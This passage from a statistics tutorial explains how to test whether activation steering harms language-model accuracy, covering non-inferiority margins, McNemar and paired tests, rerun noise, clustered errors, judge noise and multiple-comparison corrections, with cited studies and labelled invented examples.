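In all four cases, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, so testing only those prompts would have suggested four successes. Luo and colleagues conclude that the three failures look more like general opposition to the user than correction of facts.

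These failures are stronger evidence of harm than a failed test usually provides. If the confidence intervals are roughly symmetric, both continuation scores fell by more than 0.10 even at the favourable end of their intervals. DeepSeek's choice score clearly fell too, but possibly by less than the 0.10 margin.

The margin is questionable because the same 0.10 applies to two scales on which effects differ greatly in size. Higher scores also didn't always mean better answers. In the one case that passed, accuracy stayed at 98.4% when the user was right and fell from 79.7% to 78.1% when the user was wrong.

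The results were more favourable when three people rated the text that the models wrote. The margin here was a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of responses that stated the correct fact, and both models passed when the user was right. DeepSeek's share rose by 3.1 points, with a lower bound of −6.3, and Qwen's didn't change. Written answers are closer to what a user would experience, but 10 points is a generous margin and the responses were limited to 64 tokens.

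### Intervals for small samples

Qwen's lower bound in the human ratings was exactly zero, presumably because no answer changed and every bootstrap resample therefore showed no change. This bound overstates the certainty, because with no losses among 64 facts, the true share of lost answers could still be as high as 6.9% at the 99% confidence level, though that is also within the margin.

For right-or-wrong answers in small samples, Tango's 1998 score interval is a better choice. It calculates the standard error implied by each possible true drop and keeps the drops that are compatible with the data. If none of 50 answers flips, the upper bound on the drop is zero with the ordinary formula and 5.1 points with Tango's. With six losses and no gains on 100 questions, the bounds are 9.9 and 11.2 points, so the result would pass a 10-point margin only with the ordinary formula. In Example A, the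 two bounds differ by less than 0.1 points.

### Significant but trivial drops

The opposite mistake is to treat a significant drop as a meaningful one. With enough questions, almost any true drop becomes significant, however small. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology paper, describes how a result can be both significant and equivalent, which happens when the 95% interval excludes zero and the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The effect is then real but too small to care about. Singh's counts imply that 11 of the 1,707 comparisons were of this kind.

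Kübler and colleagues, for example, tested compressed models on more than 20,000 questions. The upper bounds below follow from their counts of lost and gained answers.

| Model and compression | Drop in points | One-sided p-value for a drop | Upper 95% bound on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.10 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.79 | 0.000017 | 1.10 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
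| 70B, 8-bit integer weights and activations | 0.61 | 0.000013 | 0.84 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same p-value, but only the fourth would pass a 1-point margin. Its p-value of 0.000013 is very strong evidence that compression made the model worse, but the same data show that the loss is under 1 point. Krishnamachari advises reporting the size of an effect and its interval first and the p-value last. That order would keep readers from mistaking strong evidence of harm for evidence of a large harm.

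## What if answers vary between runs or questions are related?

A model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even without steering. Paired tests account for this variation as long as each question contributes one delta and the questions are unrelated. They become unreliable when an analyst counts repeated answers to one question, or several questions about one passage, as separate evidence.

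### Why the same model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Temperature zero doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same prompt can be placed in different batches on different runs. The resulting differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*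 (2026), they can change the output when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Many such changes are harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of "the" becoming "that", which may not affect whether the answer is right.

Kübler and colleagues measured how often scores change for such reasons by rerunning Llama 3.1 8B on their 25,282 questions with changes that in theory make no difference.

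| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same command again) | 1.3% |
| One graphics chip instead of eight | 2.4% |
| An older type of chip | 2.7% |
| Different software to run the model | 2.8% |

Nearly all the flips in the plain rerun came from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Of its 5,000 answers, 162 went from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right, a flip rate of 6.6%. There were three flips among the other 20,282 questions. MATH requires long written solutions, which probably give near-ties more chances to occur.

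Losses and gains almost cancel here, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.87. Rerun noise therefore doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it hides small effects. With a flip rate of 6.6% on 5,000 questions, the minimum detectable drop is about 1 point, even for a vector that adds no flips of its own. The table also gives steering studies a reason to run the unsteered baseline on the same software and hardware as the steered model.

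### A lost answer is not proof of harm

When answers vary between runs, the model has some chance of answering each question correctly, and steering harms its performance on a question if it lowers that chance. A single change from a correct answer without steering to a wrong answer with it is weak evidence of harm. If the chance is 50% in both conditions, one independent attempt in each will produce this result 25% of the time.

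*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test add-on tools for AI agents, shows that a few repeats don't solve the problem. Suppose the model attempts a question three times in each condition, with a 50% chance of success each time. It gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 right with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The two conditions tie with probability (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64 = 20/64. The remaining 44/64 splits evenly, so the steered count is lower with probability 22/64, or about 34%, even though steering has no effect.

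On 500 such questions, about 172 (34%) would appear to be harmed, although the true figure is zero. Adding questions makes the 34% more stable but no closer to zero. With more attempts per question, ties become rarer and the percentage rises, reaching 41% at ten attempts per condition.

Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for the change on each question, with the intervals wide enough to hold for all the questions at once. The analyst can then report the share of questions that are confidently harmed (the whole interval is a loss) and the share that are possibly harmed (only part of the interval is a loss). No study in the review did this. The method requires many attempts at each question. With 500 questions and a simple correction for that many comparisons, even a question that went from always right to always wrong would need nine attempts per condition to count as confidently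 harmed.

A check that takes less compute is to rerun the baseline without the intervention, as a placebo. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, did this for a program that briefly takes over from a robot's control model when the robot seems stuck. In a simulated hammering task, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded when repeated with the program, but 43.2% also succeeded on a plain rerun. Among successful runs, 29.1% failed when repeated with the program, compared with 36.8% on a plain rerun, so those failures don't show that the program did damage.

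Their robot results also show why both conditions should run in the same session. Across eleven launches with identical code, the unaltered model's success rate on the same 324 episodes varied by 14.5 points. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points, and they don't explain the excess. Researchers who reused an old baseline could mistake such a shift for an effect of steering.

### Why the flip rate is a poor measure of harm

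It may seem natural to compare the flip rate under steering with the flip rate of a plain rerun. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why this can miss real effects. They study audits that change only a patient's demographic description and check whether a clinical AI agent acts differently. They call the rate at which the agent's action changes between identical runs the instability floor. Applied to steering, with success chances p₀ unsteered and p₁ steered on a question, their result is

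expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose steering lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%. The floors, meaning the flip rates expected between two runs of the same condition, are 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% without steering and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% with it, which average 49%. The expected flip rate between the two conditions is 50%, so a 10-point loss of accuracy raises the flip rate only 1 point above the average floor. The direction of the flips is far more informative, since 30% of paired attempts go from right to wrong and 20% go from wrong to right. The exact McNemar test uses this imbalance, and it remains valid with a single attempt per question in each condition.

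The floor, meaning how often identical runs disagree, varies widely, so a floor measured on one model and setup is a poor guide to another. On 16 invented patient cases, the main model's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs, and across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. At temperature zero, three of the four models that ran locally no longer differed between identical runs, but another model, on a hosted service, still did in 22 of 960 comparisons.

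### Repeated attempts are not extra questions

Suppose someone runs Example A (invented) four times at temperature zero and gets the same answers every time. Counting each answer as a separate question gives 2,000 questions, with 128 losses and 80 gains. The drop is still 2.4 points, but the standard error halves from 1.44 points to 0.72 and the exact two-sided p-value falls from 0.126 to about 0.001, even though the three extra runs add no information. Kübler and colleagues point out that with enough copies, any excess of losses over gains would give a p-value arbitrarily close to zero.

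At higher temperatures, repeated attempts contain new information, but only about these 500 questions, not the rest of the pool. The remedy is to average each question's scores before testing. If the model gets a question right in three of four unsteered attempts and two of four steered ones, the delta is −0.25. A paired t-test or permutation test then uses 500 deltas instead of 2,000. The exact McNemar test no longer applies, because the deltas can take values other than −1, 0 and 1.

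How much this helps depends on how much of the noise comes from rerunning. The relation between flips and floors gives

variance of an averaged delta = (v − f) + f/K

Here v is the variance of a delta from single attempts, f is the average floor of the two conditions, and K is the number of attempts per condition. Repeated attempts reduce only the part of the variance due to f. The rest, v − f, exists because steering affects some questions more than others. In Example A, v is 0.1034. Suppose reruns showed that f is 0.08, also an invented figure.

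| Attempts per condition | Standard error | Minimum detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 1.13 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 0.93 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 0.79 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0.68 points | 1.9 points |

One attempt at each of 1,000 questions takes as many model answers as two attempts at each of 500, but would give a smaller standard error (1.02 points). Adding new questions is therefore better when they are available, and repeats are mainly useful for benchmarks that can't be extended.

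*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. In one case, two training runs that started from the same model were tested on the same 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised it to 3.5. A steered model is also closely related to its baseline, so similar gains are plausible at modest steering strengths. The paper also warns against using the spread of average scores across reruns as the only error bar, because every rerun uses the same questions and the spread therefore leaves out the variation due to which questions were chosen.

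*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a study of 67 behaviours, applies the same principle to steering. It generated 20 responses per prompt, four at each of five strengths, and fitted a line to the judge scores to get one slope per prompt. With 96 prompts, the t-test used 96 slopes rather than 1,920 scores.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns every chance above 50% into certain success and the rest into certain failure. The variance of the scores is then 1/4, the same as with one random attempt per question, whereas averaging many attempts would bring it close to 1/12. A lower temperature also changes the model's behaviour, so the results may no longer apply to the model that people will use. If the answer is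 a single token, Miller suggests using the probability of the right token as the score, which removes the sampling noise without repeats.

### Questions that share a passage or template

Different questions can be related too. A reading benchmark may ask ten questions about one passage, and if steering makes the model misread that passage, it could get all ten wrong. An ordinary test would count that one misreading as ten independent errors. The same problem arises with translations of one question, or with arithmetic questions that use the same template with different numbers.

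Clustered standard errors allow for this. For each passage, add up the differences between its deltas and the overall mean delta, and call the sum S. Then

SE = (1/n) × √(sum of S² over all passages)

If the deltas on a passage tend to have the same sign, they add up before being squared, and the standard error rises. Unrelated deltas partly cancel, so the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. The formula also handles repeated attempts. On the fourfold copy of Example A, with each question's four copies treated as one cluster, it gives the original standard error of 1.44 points.

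Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

These ratios are for the scores of single models. A difficult passage lowers both the steered and the unsteered score, so pairing may remove some of the correlation between questions on the same passage. A steering study therefore has to calculate the ratio from its own deltas. Suppose Example A consisted of 100 passages with five questions each, and deltas on the same passage had a correlation of 0.25. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 1.41, to 2.0 points. The 95% interval would run from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

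The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that works like the ordinary bootstrap but draws whole passages, keeping all the questions on each one together. The *evalci* library uses it both for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers to one question. In a permutation test, the equivalent step is to reverse the signs of all the deltas on a passage together.

For each task, Sheng and colleagues ran three repeats of 324 starting scenes, which gave 972 pairs of runs. They calculated McNemar p-values but warned that these might be too small, because the test treats the repeats as independent. They gave priority to intervals from a cluster bootstrap over scenes. For another version of the program, on a different task, they had a McNemar p-value of 0.001 but no bootstrap interval, so they reported the direction of the effect and did not interpret the p-value.

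Clustering made little difference for the hammering task. The program raised success by 13.5 points, with a clustered interval from 9.4 to 17.7, about as wide as 972 independent pairs would give. The changes between paired runs were largely random and differed from one repeat to the next, so a repeat was almost as informative as a new scene. But in the copied Example A, every change repeated exactly, so the repeats added no information. An analyst can't tell how much repeats add without calculating the clustered interval.

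Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters, however many answers each contains. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated their main model's instability at 13.6% from four patient cases, then at 8.7% from sixteen. With only four cases, two of the six actions also appeared never to change. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual clustered intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks and recommend a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own success rate. Mandujano Reyes describes a mixed-effects model that also estimates how much passages differ but, unlike Miller's formula, assumes that questions are equally related within every passage.

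### Random noise in judge scores

A judge adds its own randomness because it can score the same response differently when asked again. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times. The three scores matched for 68.6% of outputs, but the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 2.58 points and reached 25. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a benchmark of conversations gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

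Judge noise is already part of the spread of the deltas, so an ordinary paired test allows for it. Averaging repeated scores of each response can reduce it. In Example B (invented), the deltas have a standard deviation of 1.2 (variance 1.44). Suppose repeated scores of the same response have a standard deviation of 0.5 (variance 0.25). Each delta contains two scores, so judge noise accounts for 0.50 of the 1.44. Averaging three scores per response cuts that to 0.17 and lowers the standard error from 0.085 to 0.074. If the mean delta stayed at −0.15, the two-sided p-value would fall from 0.08 to about 0.045. The number of repeats has to be fixed in advance, since an analyst could otherwise keep adding them until the result became significant.

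Even unlimited judging of the same responses would only reduce the standard error to 0.069. Generating a new response for each score would also average out the randomness in the model's text, so it is usually better if generation takes little compute.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a study with one score per response can't calculate its own noise floor, and collects three scores per response. More judgments may be needed when a judge picks the better of two responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, judge noise was small compared with the full range of model scores but similar to the gaps between models ranked next to each other. The drops that steering studies look for are often about as small as those gaps.

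Averaging removes only random errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three scores per response but checks agreement with human ratings separately, because a judge can repeat the same wrong score. Adding prompts or repeats won't remove a judge's systematic preference for one model's style.

### One vector or a whole method?

All these calculations apply to one vector, at one strength, in one model. Someone who plans to deploy that vector only needs to test it on many questions. A claim that a steering *method* is harmless also covers untested vectors, so supporting it requires testing a sample of vectors.

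Side effects differ between vectors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering one small model towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. Raj applied one method to seven behaviours in four models, chose settings that appeared safe, and retested them on new questions. To pass, a setting had to show a clear behavioural effect and keep the lower confidence bound for each of three benchmarks within a set limit on lost accuracy. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of the non-zero settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points. A failure could therefore reflect weak evidence rather than a larger loss, but results from a single vector would still have predicted the others poorly.

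In another invented example, a researcher builds ten vectors with one method and tests each on a separate set of 500 questions. The drops are 6.4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.6 points, where negative numbers are gains, and their mean is 1.2 points. Treating the 5,000 deltas as independent, each as variable as in Example A, gives a standard error of 0.46 points and a p-value of 0.008.

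The data for a claim about the method are the ten drops. Their standard deviation is 2.05 points, so the standard error is 2.05/√10 = 0.65, and a t-test with nine degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.10. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.7. More questions per vector would measure each drop more precisely but wouldn't show how often the method produces a vector like the first one, whose drop was 6.4 points.

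## What changes when many strengths, layers and benchmarks are tested?

A steering study usually involves more than one test. Testing five strengths at each of four layers on ten benchmarks, for example, requires 200 comparisons with the unsteered model. If steering did no harm in any of them, tests at the 5% level would still produce about ten false positives. Even with ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

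### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the ten 0.5% chances. This holds even if the tests share questions.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. With m tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here are five invented p-values for a drop, one per benchmark.

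| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.044 |
| 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.048 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.200 |

Four of the drops are significant without a correction, three with Holm's correction and one with Bonferroni's. The choice of correction also changed a result in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), where one candidate passed under Holm, after six others had passed, but failed under Bonferroni.

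The last column multiplies each p-value by the number that divided its threshold, so readers can compare the result directly with 0.05. An adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one above it, which sometimes produces ties. When *evalci* compared all 36 pairs of nine models, three of the pairs it highlighted had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065.

The corrected result depends on which tests count as one family. *evalci* corrects for all 36 comparisons, although it highlights only eight, because unreported comparisons can also produce false positives. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects over every pair of systems so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which systems do best. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests into families by the claim they support.

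That paper also reports the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of even one false alarm. This less strict correction suits a first screening of many layers, where a few false leads do little harm.

### When a correction favours the claim of no harm

All of these corrections make the tests more likely to miss real harm. That is cautious when a researcher wants to claim an effect, but it makes it easier for a developer to wrongly claim that steering is harmless.

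Suppose steering lowers accuracy on one of ten benchmarks, and the test on that benchmark gives a p-value of 0.01. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so the drop is not significant and the developer can report no significant harm on any benchmark. A two-sided test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005. The developer could weaken the test further by adding forty benchmarks that steering was unlikely to affect, which would lower the threshold to 0.001.

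Correcting for many tests can make significance impossible when each p-value comes from too few resamples. Jung and colleagues, whose steering experiment changed the events in a model's stories, also tested whether the model's activations predict upcoming events better than the text so far does. One family had 1,300 tests, so the first Holm threshold was 0.000038. Each test used 10,000 bootstrap resamples, which can't give a p-value below 0.0001, so no result could have passed, however large the effect. Reaching the first threshold would have taken about 26,000 resamples. Jung and colleagues don't treat the lack of significance as evidence that the activations have no advantage.

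To claim that steering leaves every benchmark unharmed, a developer has to pass a non-inferiority test on each one. Each test can be run at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, the true drop on at least one benchmark is at least as large as the margin. The developer can make the false claim only if that benchmark also passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other benchmarks there are.

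Harmless steering often fails when it must pass every test. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power on each benchmark, which takes slightly more than twice as many questions.

The developer again needs a correction if they test ten benchmarks and claim safety only on those that passed, because each test is another chance to mistake a harmful drop for a harmless one.

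### Choosing the strength that looks harmless

A similar problem arises when researchers try several strengths and keep one with no significant drop. With 500 questions and Example A's invented flip rate, a test has about 55% power to detect a true drop of 3 points. If five strengths each cause such a drop and the tests are independent, all five drops will be significant only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so the chance that at least one strength shows no significant drop is about 95%.

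In practice, the strengths are usually tested on the same questions and against the same unsteered baseline, so the observed drops tend to be large together or small together, which lowers the figure. It is about 79% if the drops have a correlation of 0.5 and 66% if the correlation is 0.8. With perfect correlation it would be 45%, the same as for a single test.

Reporting only the smallest observed drop also makes the harm look smaller than it is. If all five true drops are 3 points, the smallest observed drop averages 1.3 points when the tests are independent and 1.8 points when their correlation is 0.5. Using the test questions to choose the best layer has the same effect.

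The remedy is to choose the strength on one set of questions and test it on another. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this separation can matter. Its scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well a response expresses the target concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. They measure how well steering works, not harm to unrelated abilities, but selection inflates both kinds of result in the same way.

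The evaluation used ten instructions and 14 strengths for each vector. The "oracle" score uses all ten instructions both to choose the best strength and to measure the score. The "fair" score uses a random half to choose the strength and the other half to measure the score. Bao and colleagues also propose learning the strength during training, so that it doesn't have to be chosen afterwards.

| Model and training objective | Fair | Oracle | Learned strength |
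|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, preference | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, preference | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.982 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, language modelling | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.919 |

The oracle scores are 17% to 20% higher than the fair ones. In every row, the score for learned strengths falls between the two, so the choice between them decides whether learned strengths come out ahead. Inflation explains only part of the gap, because five instructions are also a weaker basis for choosing a strength than ten. The fair scores also vary with the random split. For Gemma, they ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, even though each was an average over 500 concepts.

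Splitting the questions makes the test less sensitive. If 100 of the 500 questions in Example A were used to choose the strength, the minimum detectable drop on the remaining 400 would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 points. Choosing the strength on a different benchmark would leave all 500 questions for the test. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose each method's strength on separate calibration data, based on how well it controls the target behaviour. They then keep that strength for all the capability and robustness tests, so they can't pick a strength because it happened to look harmless on those tests.

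Another option is to fix the order of the tests. The analyst runs a non-inferiority test at the weakest strength, moves up one strength at a time and stops at the first failure. Every strength that passed counts as safe, and each test can use the full 5% level. The analyst can wrongly call a strength safe only if the first truly harmful strength passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Three ways to combine benchmarks

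To test whether steering did any harm at all, researchers can combine right-or-wrong results from several benchmarks into one p-value. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

- **Pooling** adds up the lost and gained answers across benchmarks and runs a single exact McNemar test on the totals. Large benchmarks count for more, and a gain on one can cancel a loss on another.
- **The largest drop** calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. To find the p-value, software simulates fair coin tosses for the flips on every benchmark, thousands of times. It then counts how often the highest simulated value is at least as large as the observed one.
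- **Fisher's method** runs a one-sided McNemar test on each benchmark, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If steering has no net effect, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. The benchmarks must be independent.

Kübler and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated data with up to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 questions each and a flip rate of 10%. In one scenario, 52% of the flips on each benchmark were losses, a drop of 0.4 points. In another, 58% of the flips on one benchmark were losses, a drop of 1.6 points, and the other benchmarks were unharmed. Pooling detected the broad harm best, the largest-drop test detected the concentrated harm best, and Fisher's method ranked second in both scenarios.

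For ten benchmarks of 5,250 questions each, the average size in the simulations, the normal approximation gives roughly the following power.

| Method | Broad harm | Concentrated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 89% | 31% |
| Largest drop | 40% | 87% |

The methods can also give conflicting results on real data. One version of Llama 3.1 8B stores its weights as 8-bit integers and keeps its activations at 16 bits.

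| Benchmark | Lost | Gained | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (very hard science) | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 10 | 3 | 0.046 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| All, pooled | 577 | 549 | 0.21 |

Pooling gives no sign of harm, because the net loss of 13 answers on GPQA is small compared with the more than 1,100 flips in total. The largest-drop test gives a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method gives 0.013.

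This is still modest evidence, because the model was one of six compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two others had much smaller p-values, so this model's p-value ranks third and must be at most 0.0125 under a Holm correction across the six. Both 0.013 and 0.014 are slightly above that.

Kübler and colleagues count a model as degraded if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 5%. That rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was lower. Results from the largest-drop test and Fisher's method change if someone splits a benchmark into subjects, while the pooled result doesn't. An analyst therefore has to choose both the method and the grouping in advance. The largest-drop test suits steering if the main worry is damage to one ability, such as mathematics.

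### Trends across strengths

Separate tests at each strength don't use the order of the strengths. If harm grows steadily with strength, a single trend test can detect it even when none of the separate tests does.

In another invented example, a model answers 500 questions without steering and again at each of strengths 1 to 4, and the flip rate between any two conditions is 10.4%.

| Strength | Right answers | Drop | Two-sided p-value |
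|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – | – |
| 1 | 397 | 0.6 points | 0.68 |
| 2 | 392 | 1.6 points | 0.27 |
| 3 | 389 | 2.2 points | 0.13 |
| 4 | 386 | 2.8 points | 0.05 |

None of the four drops is significant, and a Holm correction would raise the smallest p-value from 0.052 to 0.21. One way to test the trend is to fit a straight line through each question's five scores and run a paired t-test on the 500 slopes. Accuracy falls by 0.72 points per unit of strength, with a standard error of about 0.32, which gives a p-value of 0.026. This needs no correction because it is a single test that uses all five conditions.

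A straight line can also be misleading. If harm appears only above some strength, the fitted line will show harm at weaker strengths too. If the study steers in both directions and both do harm, the slope may be close to zero, so each direction needs its own test. Even a clear trend doesn't show whether a particular strength is acceptable. That still takes a non-inferiority test at that strength.

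Bao and colleagues tested steering vectors at 50%, 80% and 100% of their learned strength on shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. For Gemma-2 9B with the language-modelling objective, average MMLU accuracy fell from 74.0% without steering to 71.4%, 67.2% and 54.2% at the three strengths. The first drop, of 2.6 points, could easily be noise on a small benchmark, but the larger drops at higher strengths make it more likely to be real. Across three models, two training objectives and two benchmarks, accuracy fell at every step in 10 of 12 sequences. In the other two, it rose by less than a point between 80% and 100% strength.

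Jung and colleagues also steered a model towards or away from events that change social relationships, at six strengths from 1 to 32, with 100 stories per condition. At each strength, they grouped the two comparisons with the unsteered model into one Holm family and two comparisons with a random direction into another. They did not correct across strengths, so they call the full range descriptive. Across six families of either kind, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be about 26%.

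At strength 4, steering towards social events raised their share by 5.9 points and steering away lowered it by 5.6. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but both Holm-adjusted p-values are 0.055, so neither result counts as significant. Both are more believable because the effect of steering away grew with strength. From strength 2 upwards, it lowered the share by 2.4, 5.6, 13.7, 24.4 and 32.7 points.

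The choice of families didn't change the main finding. At strengths 16 and 32, all four p-values were below 0.001 and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 12 comparisons. Selection is a greater concern, because Jung and colleagues chose this model after a pilot in which steering worked on it and failed on another. The random seeds of the 30 pilot stories per condition were also among the 100 in the main experiment, so the researchers don't present the main experiment as an independent replication. In the pilot, steering towards social events at strength 4 raised their share by 12.3 points, which was significant and about twice the estimate from the main experiment.

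## Can an unchanged average hide real harm?

The paired t-test and the exact McNemar test both test for a net change, so improvement on some questions can cancel harm on others. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, with 200 in each of five subjects, steering could make 60 correct arithmetic answers wrong and 60 wrong law answers correct, and change nothing else.

| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | Exact two-sided p-value |
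|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 0 | −30 points | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Law | 0 | 60 | +30 points | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

A non-inferiority test on all the questions doesn't detect the problem either. The standard error is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points, so the upper bound on the drop is 1.8 points. This is below a 2-point margin, so the steered model passes. That result is correct for this mix of subjects, but for a user whose questions are 40% arithmetic and 10% law, the same changes add up to a 9-point drop.

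### Looking for harm in part of a benchmark

The simplest safeguard is to list the groups before seeing any results, using the benchmark's existing labels. The analyst can then test each group with a Holm correction, or run the largest-drop test across them.

Suppose the 500 questions in Example A (invented) come from two subjects, with 26 flips in each. In the first subject, the steered model loses 20 correct answers and gains 6, for a two-sided p-value of 0.009, or 0.019 after the Holm correction. In the second, it loses 12 and gains 14, and the p-value is 0.85. The first subject shows significant harm, although the p-value for the whole benchmark was 0.126.

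A significant drop in only one of the two subjects doesn't prove that steering affects them differently, so the difference needs its own test. Fisher's exact test (not the Fisher's method used to combine benchmarks) compares the share of flips that are losses, here 20 of 26 against 12 of 26, and gives a p-value of 0.045.

The same split is much weaker evidence if the analyst finds it after seeing the results. If they tried ten ways of splitting the questions in two and reported the most lopsided of the twenty groups, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value from 0.009 to 0.19. In the extreme case, they could call the 32 lost answers a subgroup. It would contain no gains, so the p-value would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a harmless vector could produce one just as small. A pattern found in the results needs to be tested on new questions.

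Another option, which doesn't require grouping the prompts, is to decide in advance to look at the worst-affected ones. Luo and colleagues did this for the behaviour their anti-sycophancy vector was meant to change. On 128 prompts, steering raised the model's score for the desired answer by 4.2 on average, but the seventh-worst change was a fall of 1.5. The average gain was larger than with any of the 320 random directions they tried, while the seventh-worst change did not stand out from the seventh-worst changes under those directions. This comparison is needed because the worst few of 128 noisy changes will look bad under any vector. Luo and colleagues don't know how much power this part of their test had, so they don't treat the vector's failure to stand out as evidence of harm.

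### Are flips evidence of harm?

Reporting losses and gains separately at least shows how much they cancelled each other out. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) does this for ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines some of six numbers to reach a target. Without steering, the paper's 3-million-parameter model solved 71% of the puzzles. The researchers tried to steer it towards correct solutions and counted the problems on which it did better or worse. These are three of their results on 256 problems, with exact p-values calculated from the counts.

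| How they built the vector | Improved | Worsened | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Direct optimisation for correct answers | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Weights of a classifier that predicts correctness | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |

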